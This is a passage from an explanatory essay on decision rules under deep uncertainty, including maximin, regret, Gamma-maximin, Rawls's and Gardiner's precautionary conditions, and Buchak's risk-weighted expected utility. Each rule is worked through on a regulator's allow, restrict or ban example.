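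This violates a standard requirement of consistent choice, that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options are removed (Stewart 2024, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*). Ban is acceptable on the list of four but not on the list of three.

Adding an option can justify a change of mind about the others. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon because the steak might be bad. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both but switches to steak, because only good restaurants serve such dishes. Defend, however, provides no information about whether the technology is dangerous, so adding it does not justify the regulator's change of mind.

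The obvious repair of calculating regret for only two acts at a time can also produce a cycle. Luce and Raiffa use three acts whose payoffs in three states are (10, 5, 1) for *A*, (0, 10, 4) for *B* and (5, 2, 10) for *C*. *A* beats *B* because its largest regret is 5, against 10 for *B*. In the same way, *B* beats *C* (6 against 8) and *C* beats *A* (5 against 9).

### Complete ignorance

The duplicate-state condition is most attractive to people who think ignorance should mean having no information at all about the states. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) analyze this kind of ignorance in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, which first appeared in 1972. In their framework, nothing favors one state over another, and there is no fixed list of states. They assume that choices are consistent across lists of options, that labels and duplicate states don't matter, and that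 an act is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every state. They prove from these assumptions that only an act's best and worst outcomes can affect the choice.

A blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), gives a short version of the proof. Applied to Restrict, whose payoffs are 80, 50 and −60, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose there are only two states. An act that yields 80 in one and −60 in the other is as good as an act with those payoffs swapped, because the labels of the states don't matter.
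2. Split one of the states into two duplicates, which changes nothing. One act now yields 80 in one state and −60 in two, and the other yields 80 in two states and −60 in one. They are still equally good.
3. Relabel the states so that the payoffs are (80, −60, −60) and (80, 80, −60). In every state, Restrict does at least as well as (80, −60, −60) and no better than (80, 80, −60). Since those two acts are equally good, Restrict must be exactly as good as both.

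Restrict's payoff in the troublesome state could therefore be anything from −60 to 80 without affecting the choice. The theorem does not specify how to weigh the best outcome against the worst, so it allows maximin, maximax and Hurwicz's rule, among others.

This has a strange consequence when there are many states. Suppose one act yields a value of 1 in each of 99 states and 0 in the hundredth, and another yields 0 in the first 99 and 1 in the hundredth. Under complete ignorance the two are equally good, yet most people would choose the first. Hurwicz's defenders reply that this choice assumes the 99 states are together more likely than the hundredth, which a completely ignorant person has no grounds to believe.

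In the proof, (80, 80, −60) also ranks level with (80, −60, −60), which conflicts with common sense because the first is better in one state and never worse. Maximin has the same flaw. If a ban with an exemption for harmless research yielded 10 in the benign state and 0 in the others, maximin would rate it no higher than the plain ban. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. But splitting a state can turn a single worst outcome into two, so leximin violates the duplicate-state condition.

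*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) generalizes the conflict into a theorem that no rule can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must always rank an act above another when it is sometimes better and never worse, be transitive, ignore labels and duplicate states, and keep its ranking when new acts are added. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the states. This dependence is the usual objection to assigning equal probabilities, so that objection applies to rival rules too. The theorem doesn't help the regulator choose a list of states, and Gustafsson doesn't claim to have solved that problem.

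Another response is to relax transitivity. In *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, Congar and Maniquet require only a weaker form of it, along with several other conditions, and find that only three rules satisfy them all. The protective rule ignores any states in which two acts have the same outcome and compares the worst outcomes in the rest. The hazardous rule does the same with the best outcomes, and a neutral rule combines the two. In the regulator's table, no two acts have the same outcome in any state, so the protective rule selects Ban and the hazardous rule selects Allow.

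### Break-even analysis

Regulators are seldom completely ignorant. Consider again the committee on which one member puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. Suppose its members accept that the probability, *p*, lies somewhere in that range, and divide the remaining probability evenly between the benign and troublesome states. The expected utilities are then:

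- Allow: 70(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 70 − 1070*p*
- Restrict: 65(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 65 − 125*p*
- Ban: 0

| Probability of catastrophe | Allow | Restrict | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **68.9** | 64.9 | 0 |
| 0.53% | **64.3** | **64.3** | 0 |
| 20% | −144 | **40** | 0 |

Break-even analysis means finding the probability at which two acts are equally good and checking whether the whole plausible range lies on one side of it. Compared with Allow, Restrict costs an average of 5 if there is no catastrophe and saves 940 if there is one, so the two break even when *p* is 5 ÷ 945, or about 0.53 percent. The committee's range includes that figure, so its members can't yet choose between Allow and Restrict. Restrict and Ban break even at 52 percent, far above the range, so the committee can reject Ban without agreeing on a probability.

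The analysis also helps the committee decide what to investigate. Evidence that raised the bottom of the range from 0.1 to 0.6 percent would settle the choice in favor of Restrict, but evidence that lowered the top from 20 to 10 percent wouldn't help the committee choose.

The break-even point depends on the probabilities of the other states. It was about 1.8 percent in earlier examples because the troublesome state, in which Restrict does better than Allow, had a probability of 10 percent. If that state is impossible, the break-even point rises to its maximum of about 2.1 percent. A regulator who is sure that *p* lies between 2.1 and 45 percent can therefore choose Restrict without deciding how to divide the remaining probability among the other states.

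### Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility

An act is E-admissible if at least one prior in the set gives it the highest expected utility. For the committee, Allow is best when *p* is below 0.53 percent and Restrict is best above that, so both are E-admissible and Ban is not. Maximin would still select Ban, even though both committee members, and anyone whose estimate lies between theirs, would consider it worse than Restrict. When people accept a range like this one, ordinary maximin discards information they all share.

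Two acts, Restrict and Allow, are E-admissible. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed first eliminating the acts that are not E-admissible, then comparing the worst outcomes of those that remain. The committee would therefore choose Restrict, whose worst outcome is −60, over Allow, whose worst is −1000.

Gamma-maximin, which selects the act with the highest minimum expected utility across the set of priors, also selects Restrict. The minimums are −144 for Allow, 40 for Restrict and 0 for Ban. If the set contains only one prior, Gamma-maximin is the same as maximizing expected utility. If the set contains every possible prior, it is the same as maximin, because for each act some prior assigns probability 1 to the worst outcome.

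The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule a foundation in 1989, much as Savage had done for expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, show that people whose preferences meet the following conditions choose as though they had a set of priors and followed Gamma-maximin:

- **Completeness and transitivity:** they can compare any two acts, and their comparisons never form a cycle.
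- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the chances of the outcomes never reverses a clear preference.
- **Monotonicity:** an act that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with something that yields the same result in every state doesn't change which is better.

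Ellsberg's urn shows why the last two conditions differ from those for expected utility. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have unknown chances of winning. If a coin toss decides which bet a person gets, the chance is exactly 1/3, however many balls are black. The mixture removes the ambiguity, so someone who dislikes ambiguity may prefer it to either bet.

Expected utility requires a stronger form of independence, in which mixing two acts with any third act leaves their order unchanged. Someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black would have to keep that preference if each bet had a 50% chance of being swapped for a bet on yellow. But mixing black with yellow gives a known 1/3 chance of winning, while mixing red with yellow gives a chance anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. A person who dislikes ambiguity will therefore reverse the preference. Certainty-independence allows this reversal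 because it covers only mixtures with a constant result, which can't cancel out ambiguity.

If the person prefers at least one act to another, their preferences determine a unique set of priors. Like Savage's theorem, this result doesn't show which priors the evidence supports. It also doesn't show that everyone ought to dislike ambiguity.

Gamma-maximin can also select an act that no prior favors. Suppose a person may take at most one of Elga's two bets on a coin. One bet wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails, and the other does the reverse. For any probability of heads, at least one bet has an expected value of 2.5 or more. But if the set of priors contains every probability from 0 to 1, each bet has a lowest expected value of −10, so Gamma-maximin selects declining both, which has a value of 0.

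In the regulator's table, Gamma-maximin's choice depends only on the highest probability of catastrophe in the set. If a third person who puts it at 60 percent joins the committee, Restrict's lowest expected utility falls from 40 to −10, and the rule selects Ban. This would happen even if the other two members thought the newcomer was almost certainly wrong, because the rule does not weight priors by their plausibility. An AI regulator who admitted every published estimate would have to include Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent, and that estimate alone would lead the rule to select Ban.

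## The conditions under which maximin is reasonable

Maximin would select Ban in the regulator's table even if the technology's benefits were a thousand times larger. Hardly anyone wants to make every decision that way. Even the philosopher John Rawls, the rule's best-known defender, wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) that maximin is not in general a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty. He thought it reasonable only in special circumstances.

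### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls was looking for fair principles for a society. He imagined people choosing them in what he called the original position, where nobody knows whether they will turn out to be rich or poor, talented or untalented. Any of them could end up among the worst off, so he needed to know when it makes sense to choose by the worst outcome. He borrowed his answer from the economist William Fellner. It makes sense when:

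1. The chooser cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or has only very insecure estimates.
2. The chooser cares little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Maximin ignores probabilities, which does no harm if the chooser has no probabilities worth using. It also ignores everything an option offers above its worst outcome, which does little harm if the chooser hardly wants more than the minimum that maximin secures. Giving up possible gains for security is worthwhile only if the other options could go badly wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that the secured minimum must be acceptable. If the minimum would leave the chooser to starve, for example, they have good reason to gamble.

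Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree, and he argued that the original position comes close to this. People there have no basis for calculating their chances of being born into any particular group. His principles would secure them equal basic liberties and a decent minimum, while a society that maximized total or average welfare might restrict some people's liberty for the benefit of others. He also thought people should be more skeptical of poorly supported probabilities when they must justify a fundamental decision to others, as a regulator often must.

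Rawls also argued that a society should arrange its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. Economists call this principle maximin too, but Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that it is very different from the rule for choosing under uncertainty. A regulator could accept the principle about how to treat the people who have least without accepting the rule about how to treat the worst possible outcome, and vice versa.

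Two of Rawls's numerical examples show how much the case for maximin depends on the payoffs. In one, a person chooses among three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances holds. The first decision could lose $700 or gain up to $1,200, the second could lose $800 or gain up to $1,400, and the third gains $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third. That looks sensible, partly because the third decision would also have the highest average gain if the circumstances were equally likely, at $633 against $433 for each of the others.

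The other example resembles Luce and Raiffa's choice between a small certain payoff and a chance of a large one. The first option yields either 0 or *n*, the second yields either 1/*n* or 1, and maximin selects the second however large *n* is. Rawls agreed that following the rule becomes irrational once *n* is large enough. He replied that such lopsided choices don't arise in designing a just society, because his other principles rule them out. A regulator can't rule them out, because a new technology might offer an enormous benefit.

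### Gardiner's core principle

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that permit or require protective action before a serious harm is scientifically established. Critics call it vague or extreme. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it by proposing a core version, under which one chooses by maximin when Rawls's conditions hold.

Sunstein retells Gardiner's opening example, a choice between two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing A for an extra $50 would be foolhardy. But if the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million, A might be the better choice, so it matters that the probability is unknown.

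Gardiner also required the outcomes to be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block any proposal by inventing a horrible enough result. According to Hopster (2021), other philosophers have similar requirements. Henry Shue calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Carter and Peterson call theirs a "de minimis requirement", after a legal maxim about trifles.

"Realistic" is hard to define without using probabilities. If it means "more likely than one in a million", the regulator needs at least a rough lower limit for a probability that is assumed to be unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from David Resnik, who avoids numbers by judging a threat on the scientific arguments for it, such as its fit with accepted theory and whether anything similar has happened before. But Resnik accepts that a threat can be plausible in this sense and still be almost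 impossible, and maximin would give such a threat full weight.

### Climate change, crops and nuclear power

Gardiner's everyday example of reasonable precaution is insurance, where people pay a modest premium to avoid ruin. The example is imperfect because insurers have statistics on fires and thefts. Expected utility can also explain why people buy insurance, since losing a house hurts far more than paying many small premiums.

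Climate change fits the conditions better. The climate system is so complex that the size, timing and distribution of the damage are uncertain, and the damage may be catastrophic. Gardiner argued that the remaining condition also holds, because stabilizing emissions would be expensive but manageable for the world economy. He thought that opponents of strong climate policy mostly dispute whether the conditions hold, not whether precaution is right when they do.

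Sunstein disputes that, in the case of climate change, we care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. He argues that following maximin would require enormous immediate spending, and that the resulting energy prices would probably cause significant unemployment and poverty. But Sunstein is considering an attempt to eliminate the worst case, whereas Gardiner was considering a manageable program to stabilize emissions. Someone may care little about the cost of Gardiner's program but a great deal about the cost of eliminating the worst case, so the same danger can meet the condition about gains for one policy and fail it for the other.

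Gardiner thought there was also a reasonable case for applying the principle to genetically modified crops. In Sunstein's (2005) account of the dispute over these crops, many Europeans argued that strict regulation was justified because real harm was possible and its extent was uncertain. Many Americans replied that the likely benefits far exceeded the likely harms. Sunstein later pointed out that strict rules might take a cheap source of nutrition away from people in extreme poverty. A regulator who decides for everyone can't assume that hungry people care as little about slightly cheaper food as a well-fed shopper may.

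Elster applied maximin to energy in *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979). The worst outcome of nuclear power is worse than the worst outcome of fossil fuels, so maximin favors fossil fuels. In 1977, the choice of rule had already led to conflicting advice in the United States, even though both sides agreed on the data. The Union of Concerned Scientists tried to avoid the worst possible outcome and advised against nuclear power, while a study by the Ford Foundation and the MITRE Corporation compared expected values and advised in favor of nuclear power.

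Elster argued that maximin is right when the options have equally good best outcomes. Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem supports this, since it shows that only the best and worst outcomes matter under complete ignorance. If the best outcomes are equal, the choice can depend only on the worst ones. But it is doubtful that nuclear power and fossil fuels have equally good best outcomes, because a nuclear plant produces almost no carbon dioxide while it runs. And if burning fossil fuels could lead to catastrophic warming, it is no longer obvious which option has the worse worst outcome.

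Sunstein wrote in 2024 that the crop and nuclear examples look badly out of date, and he took this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies. Rawls's conditions depend on what people know and want, so a technology can meet them when it is new and stop meeting them once researchers have studied its dangers or people rely on its benefits.

### Harsanyi's job offer

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much the person wants to go to Chicago. Harsanyi added that someone who took the rule seriously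 could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

His underlying complaint was that maximin is discontinuous. As the probability of a crash shrinks toward zero, a reasonable person will at some point accept the flight. Someone following maximin refuses it even at one in a billion and accepts it only when a crash is impossible.

None of these examples meets Rawls's conditions. Airlines' safety records provide good probabilities, and the traveler cares a lot about the better job. Rawls later agreed with Harsanyi that maximin would be irrational as a general rule, but replied that he had never proposed it as one.

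Harsanyi anticipated this defense. He granted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the option it selects has an expected utility equal or close to the highest available. When maximin and expected utility maximization lead to very different decisions, he thought the latter was always the better rule to follow.

Break-even analysis supports much of this. If the cautious option does worse by *g* when things go well and better by *s* when they go badly, the break-even probability of things going badly is *g* ÷ (*g* + *s*). Rawls's conditions make *g* small and *s* large. If *g* is 1 and *s* is 1,000, the break-even probability is about 0.1 percent. For anyone who thinks the danger is more likely than that, maximizing expected utility also favors the cautious option. For anyone who thinks it is less likely, caution lowers expected utility by at most 1.

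So when the conditions hold, maximin is a shortcut to roughly the decision that expected utility would support. It is still useful, because a committee whose members put the danger at 0.5 percent and 20 percent can use it without settling their disagreement. But this defense holds only when *g* is small, and maximin itself does not take *g* into account.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but an attractive one in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might already favor removing the worst case, in one because it is fairly likely and in the other because it is unlikely but enormous. The third is a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow larger. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, the only one in which maximin can guide a choice that expected utility can't without a probability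 supplied from elsewhere.

### Infinite risk aversion

The economist Richard Musgrave objected in 1974 that people would follow maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk, meaning that they would never accept a lower minimum for the chance of a larger gain, however good the odds. Most people will accept a slightly lower minimum if the possible gain is much larger.

Sunstein illustrates the objection with two options. The first offers great wealth and welfare but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option because its worst outcome is slightly better.

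The example works because it gives the probabilities. Sunstein replies that a person can refuse the miserable option here and still follow maximin when the probabilities are unknown. Risk aversion is an attitude to known odds, and this person's may be ordinary. Followers of Savage will answer that the person's choices reveal probabilities anyway, but whether those probabilities deserve any weight is already in dispute.

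Sunstein acknowledges that his reply has a limit. If a regulator doesn't know the exact probability of a terrible outcome but knows that it lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, the danger is clearly small. Insisting on maximin in that case would be close to the extreme caution that Musgrave described. Sunstein thinks regulators usually know a range of this kind, so his reply defends maximin only in unusual cases.

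### Whether the principle says too little

Some critics find the restricted version of maximin trivial because it applies when caution requires giving up almost nothing, and nobody needs a philosophical principle to justify caution then. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, for example, they should obviously pay it. Clarke (2009) makes a related complaint in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*. He grants that Gardiner's version avoids a contradiction in stronger precautionary principles, which can forbid both an action and the failure to take it, but he argues that it covers far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution want.

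The principle has some use because it helps people identify what to argue about. Two officials who disagree about a ban can ask how much they would give up by imposing it, instead of guessing at the probability of disaster. But Clarke is right that the principle's reach is limited. A supporter who wants to use maximin when caution means giving up a lot has to drop the condition about gains, and then needs another reason for ignoring those gains.

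Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single rule captures precaution. Thalos draws on navigation to argue that precaution consists of many practices, each suited to a different stage between meeting a problem and resolving it. Because these practices don't overlap, nobody can rank them from weak to strong, as Gardiner hoped to do. Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy*, also looks beyond maximin and bases climate precaution on prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. These arguments count against Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution, but they leave open whether maximin is reasonable when Rawls's conditions hold.

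### Many hazards and one budget

Governments face more than one possible catastrophe. Sunstein imagines a society with 10, 20 or even 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic and whose probabilities nobody knows. It also faces an equal number of hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. Removing any one hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it will spend its money on the potential catastrophes and may have nothing left for a dreadful event that is 90 percent likely.

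The condition about gains can therefore hold for each hazard separately but fail for all of them together. People may think it a small sacrifice to spend 5 percent of national income on protection against one catastrophe, but protection against twenty, at the same cost each, would take all of national income.

Maximin also leads to strange choices when a society cannot afford to remove every hazard. Suppose a society faces twenty hazards, any of which would destroy it, and has enough money to remove nineteen. In the worst case, it is destroyed whether or not it spends the money, but spending the money would also bring years of poverty beforehand. Applied to the budget as a whole, maximin therefore favors spending nothing, even though removing nineteen hazards would surely make the society safer.

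### Sunstein's two questions

Sunstein turns the idea behind Rawls's conditions into a rough comparison. A regulator who lacks probabilities should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much would be given up by following maximin. In his example, one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and the other's from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first, which improves the worst outcome by 1 but lowers the best outcome by 5.

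Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. If they are utilities, they already measure how much each difference matters, and caution is the better choice only if the bad outcome is more than 83 percent likely (5 ÷ 6). But suppose they are weeks of food gained or lost, and a family can survive losing five weeks' supply but not six. If the family's utility for losing six weeks' supply is −1000, and the other utilities stay as they are, caution is the better choice whenever the bad outcome is more than 0.5 percent likely.

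The comparison can also favor taking the risk. Sunstein supposes that a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin favors a ban, because a ban loses nothing. But a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, and a ban has the higher expected value only if the loss is more than 99.5 percent likely.

Sunstein finds some indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing income. Most preferred maximizing the average while leaving nobody below a decent minimum to either maximizing the average alone or following Rawls in giving priority to the worst off. A regulator could similarly rule out any act that risks a loss greater than 100. In the regulator's table, that would exclude Allow but not Restrict. Restrict would then be the best remaining choice unless catastrophe was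 more likely than not.

### The regulator's table

Suppose the regulator has no probabilities. The table then shows what each more cautious act gives up if the technology is benign and what it saves in a catastrophe. The last column gives the break-even probability of catastrophe, assuming the troublesome state is impossible.

| Choice | Gives up | Saves | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict instead of Allow | 20 | 940 | 2.1% |
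| Ban instead of Allow | 100 | 1000 | 9.1% |
| Ban instead of Restrict | 80 | 60 | 57% |

Maximin selects Ban, but Ban fails the condition about gains. It guarantees 0 and gives up a possible gain of as much as 100, which the regulator has good reason to want. The condition about unacceptable outcomes clearly holds for Allow, which could lose 1000, but it is doubtful for Restrict, which could lose at most 60. Choosing Ban over Restrict avoids that possible loss of 60 but gives up a larger possible gain.

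The case for Restrict over Allow is much stronger, because Restrict gives up a fifth of the possible benefit to avoid almost all of the possible loss. If Ban were not available, maximin would select Restrict, and the regulator could defend that choice on Rawls's grounds, provided people could accept a loss of 60.

Ban would be easier to defend if the technology were a new food dye whose best payoff was 3 under Allow and 2 under Restrict, with the catastrophic losses unchanged. Ban would then give up very little. The payoff of zero that Ban guarantees must also be acceptable. If people are dying of a disease that the technology could cure, they have good reason to reject that minimum.

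### When the sizes of the losses are uncertain

Applying maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, but arguing for its use also requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses. Without that comparison, nobody can say that the gains are small or the losses far worse. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually make rough comparisons, but he admits that it may be hard to weigh a catastrophic pandemic against the cost of huge efforts to control it.

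The sizes may be as uncertain as the probabilities. The engineers who doubt the safeguards expect a catastrophe under Restrict to cost 900 instead of 60. The benefit could be uncertain too. Sunstein warns against regulating away "miracles", outcomes with extraordinarily high payoffs and low or unknown probabilities. Suppose the benefit under Restrict might be 8, 80 or 800. The probability of catastrophe above which Ban is better than Restrict is then:

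| Benefit under Restrict | Catastrophe costs 60 | Catastrophe costs 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | 0.9% |
| 80 | 57% | 8.2% |
| 800 | 93% | 47% |

A regulator who can't rule out any of these cases can't tell whether a ban gives up little or a great deal. Assuming the worst about every number would use maximin to justify maximin. It would favor Ban by using a benefit of 8 and a cost of 900, but it would ignore the possible benefit of 800 without showing that people care little about it.

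Better information about either number would help even if the probability stayed unknown. If tests showed that the safeguards would limit the loss to 60, Ban would be the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 12 percent, even with the smallest benefit in this range. Sunstein thinks that without such evidence, no simple rule can settle the hardest cases and somebody has to make a judgment. He judges that strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some later prove excessive.

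## Giving worst cases extra weight when probabilities are known

Rawls and Gardiner defended maximin only for cases where probabilities are missing or unreliable. Lara Buchak thinks worst cases can deserve extra weight even when we know the probabilities. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she distinguishes two reasons for attending to them. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who can't assign exact probabilities should choose as though the probabilities were unfavorable. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

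### Risk-weighted expected utility

One way to calculate an act's expected utility is to start with the utility of its worst outcome, then add the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. If a catastrophe has a 0.4 percent chance and the benign and troublesome states have a 49.8 percent chance each, Allow's expected utility is −1000 + 0.996 × 1040 + 0.498 × 60, or about 65.7.

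Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) follows the same steps but first passes each probability through a risk function, *r*:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and *p*₂ the probability of getting at least *u*₂. The function runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. With that function, the regulator's acts score:

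- Allow: −1000 + 0.996² × 1040 + 0.498² × 60 = −1000 + 1031.70 + 14.88 = 46.6
- Restrict: −60 + 0.996² × 110 + 0.498² × 30 = −60 + 109.12 + 7.44 = 56.6
- Ban: 0

Expected utility narrowly favors Allow, by 65.7 to 64.5, while the risk-weighted values favor Restrict by 10 points.

Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as drawing a state twice and keeping the worse result. Catastrophe has two chances to occur, so its weight nearly doubles to 0.8 percent. The benign state counts only if it is drawn both times, so its weight halves to 24.8 percent. About two thirds of the swing toward Restrict comes from the new weights on the benign and troublesome states, and Restrict would win by 57.5 to 55 even if catastrophe were impossible. If the troublesome state has only a 10 percent chance, Restrict needs some risk of catastrophe to win, but squaring lowers the break-even probability from about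 1.8 percent to about 0.75 percent.

### How it differs from diminishing marginal utility

Economists usually explain caution about money by diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which caution can also come from a person's attitude to risk. One person loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys every cup as much as the last but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory can represent both people's preferences only by assigning the second cup less utility than the first. Buchak's theory represents the first person's caution with the utility function and the second person's with the risk function.

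Diminishing marginal utility also explains caution about small bets poorly. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if expected-utility maximizers would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who values every dollar equally also refuses the small bet, but accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

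The entries in the regulator's table are utilities, so the −1000 already reflects how much worse a large loss is than a small one. Risk avoidance adds weight on top of that. A regulator who has exaggerated the loss to be cautious should remove the exaggeration before using a risk function, or the same caution will count twice.

### Why Buchak prefers risk avoidance

Buchak argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. Under ambiguity aversion, the case for caution depends on the state of the evidence, so it disappears if scientists settle on an exact probability, even though the harm is as bad as before. Under risk avoidance, the case depends on how likely the worst outcomes are and how much worse they are than the others.

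The two attitudes can also favor different policies. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, compares three programs in a world that might turn out very badly (−100), very well (100) or in between (0). "Existential insurance" makes the bad outcome one percentage point less likely, an "existential lottery" makes the good outcome one point more likely, and a steady program adds about 1 to the middle outcome. The table below assumes that the bad and good outcomes each start with a 2 percent chance. In its last column, the insurance and the lottery might shift the probability by anywhere from zero to two points.

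| Program | Gain in expected utility | Gain with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Lowest expected gain if the effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1 | **1.97** | 0 |
| Steady program | 1 | 1.00 | **1** |
| Lottery | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Risk avoidance favors the insurance, as a supporter of precaution would expect. Ambiguity aversion counts against any program whose effect is uncertain, including one meant to prevent a disaster. This is a serious weakness in ambiguity aversion as a basis for precaution, because nobody knows exactly how much most precautions against new technologies would achieve. A person can have both attitudes, and the choice between the insurance and the steady program then depends on which is stronger.

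### Maximin as the limiting case

The function *r*(*p*) = *p*² belongs to the family *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, in which a higher *k* means more risk avoidance. As *k* grows, the weight given to every probability below 1 moves closer to zero, until only the worst outcome counts and the rule becomes maximin. With a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe, Allow is best when *k* is below about 1.1, Restrict is best from there up to about 151, and Ban is best above that.

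In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) speculates that a reasonable person might care up to five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6. Even at this limit, a person would choose Ban over Restrict only if the probability of catastrophe were above about 22 percent. Maximin goes far beyond this limit, and Buchak considers it unreasonable because it ignores the chance of doing well.

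### Consistency

Risk-weighted expected utility lets an outcome that two acts share affect the choice between them, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle. The best-known violation involves choices like these, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the lottery.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
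|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. A and B are identical on the first 89 tickets, as are C and D, and on the other eleven A matches C and B matches D, so no utilities for the prizes can make both preferences maximize expected utility. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the same utilities can produce both preferences if, for example, $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million. B scores 1 against 0.990 for A, and C scores 0.020 against 0.012 for D.

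Whether this counts for or against the theory depends on whether the choices are reasonable. Savage's followers think they are a mistake. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) object instead, in *No escape from Allais*, that the theory has trouble producing these preferences in a "grand world", where it properly applies. Each outcome in a grand world includes everything that matters to the person, so winning $1 million still leaves the rest of life uncertain. Background uncertainty can also matter for policy. Buchak notes that if the world is already uncertain enough, in a particular technical sense, even a risk-avoidant donor should choose the charity with the higher expected utility.

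People with these preferences may also lose money over a series of choices. Suppose someone holds lottery A and pays a small fee to exchange it for B. They then learn whether the ticket is among the first 89. If it is, A and B pay the same. If it isn't, B pays a certain $1 million and A offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. A now scores about 1.65 and B scores 1, so they pay another fee to switch back to A. Whichever ticket comes up, they end with what A would have paid, minus at least one fee.

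Buchak holds that people should evaluate whole paths of choices instead of each choice in isolation. A person who does this and foresees switching back will refuse to pay the first fee. That prevents the loss, but they can't get B, which they prefer, unless they can bind themselves to keep it. This may be especially hard for a government, since it can't easily bind its successors.

Considering the whole path also makes risk avoidance matter less when choices are repeated. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a coin toss for $10 or nothing is worth $2.50, less than a certain $4. But a hundred tosses together are worth about $472, more than a certain $400, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A regulator who approves hundreds of minor products can therefore roughly follow expected utility, but a possible catastrophe isn't part of a long series in which luck could cancel out.

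### Whose attitude to risk

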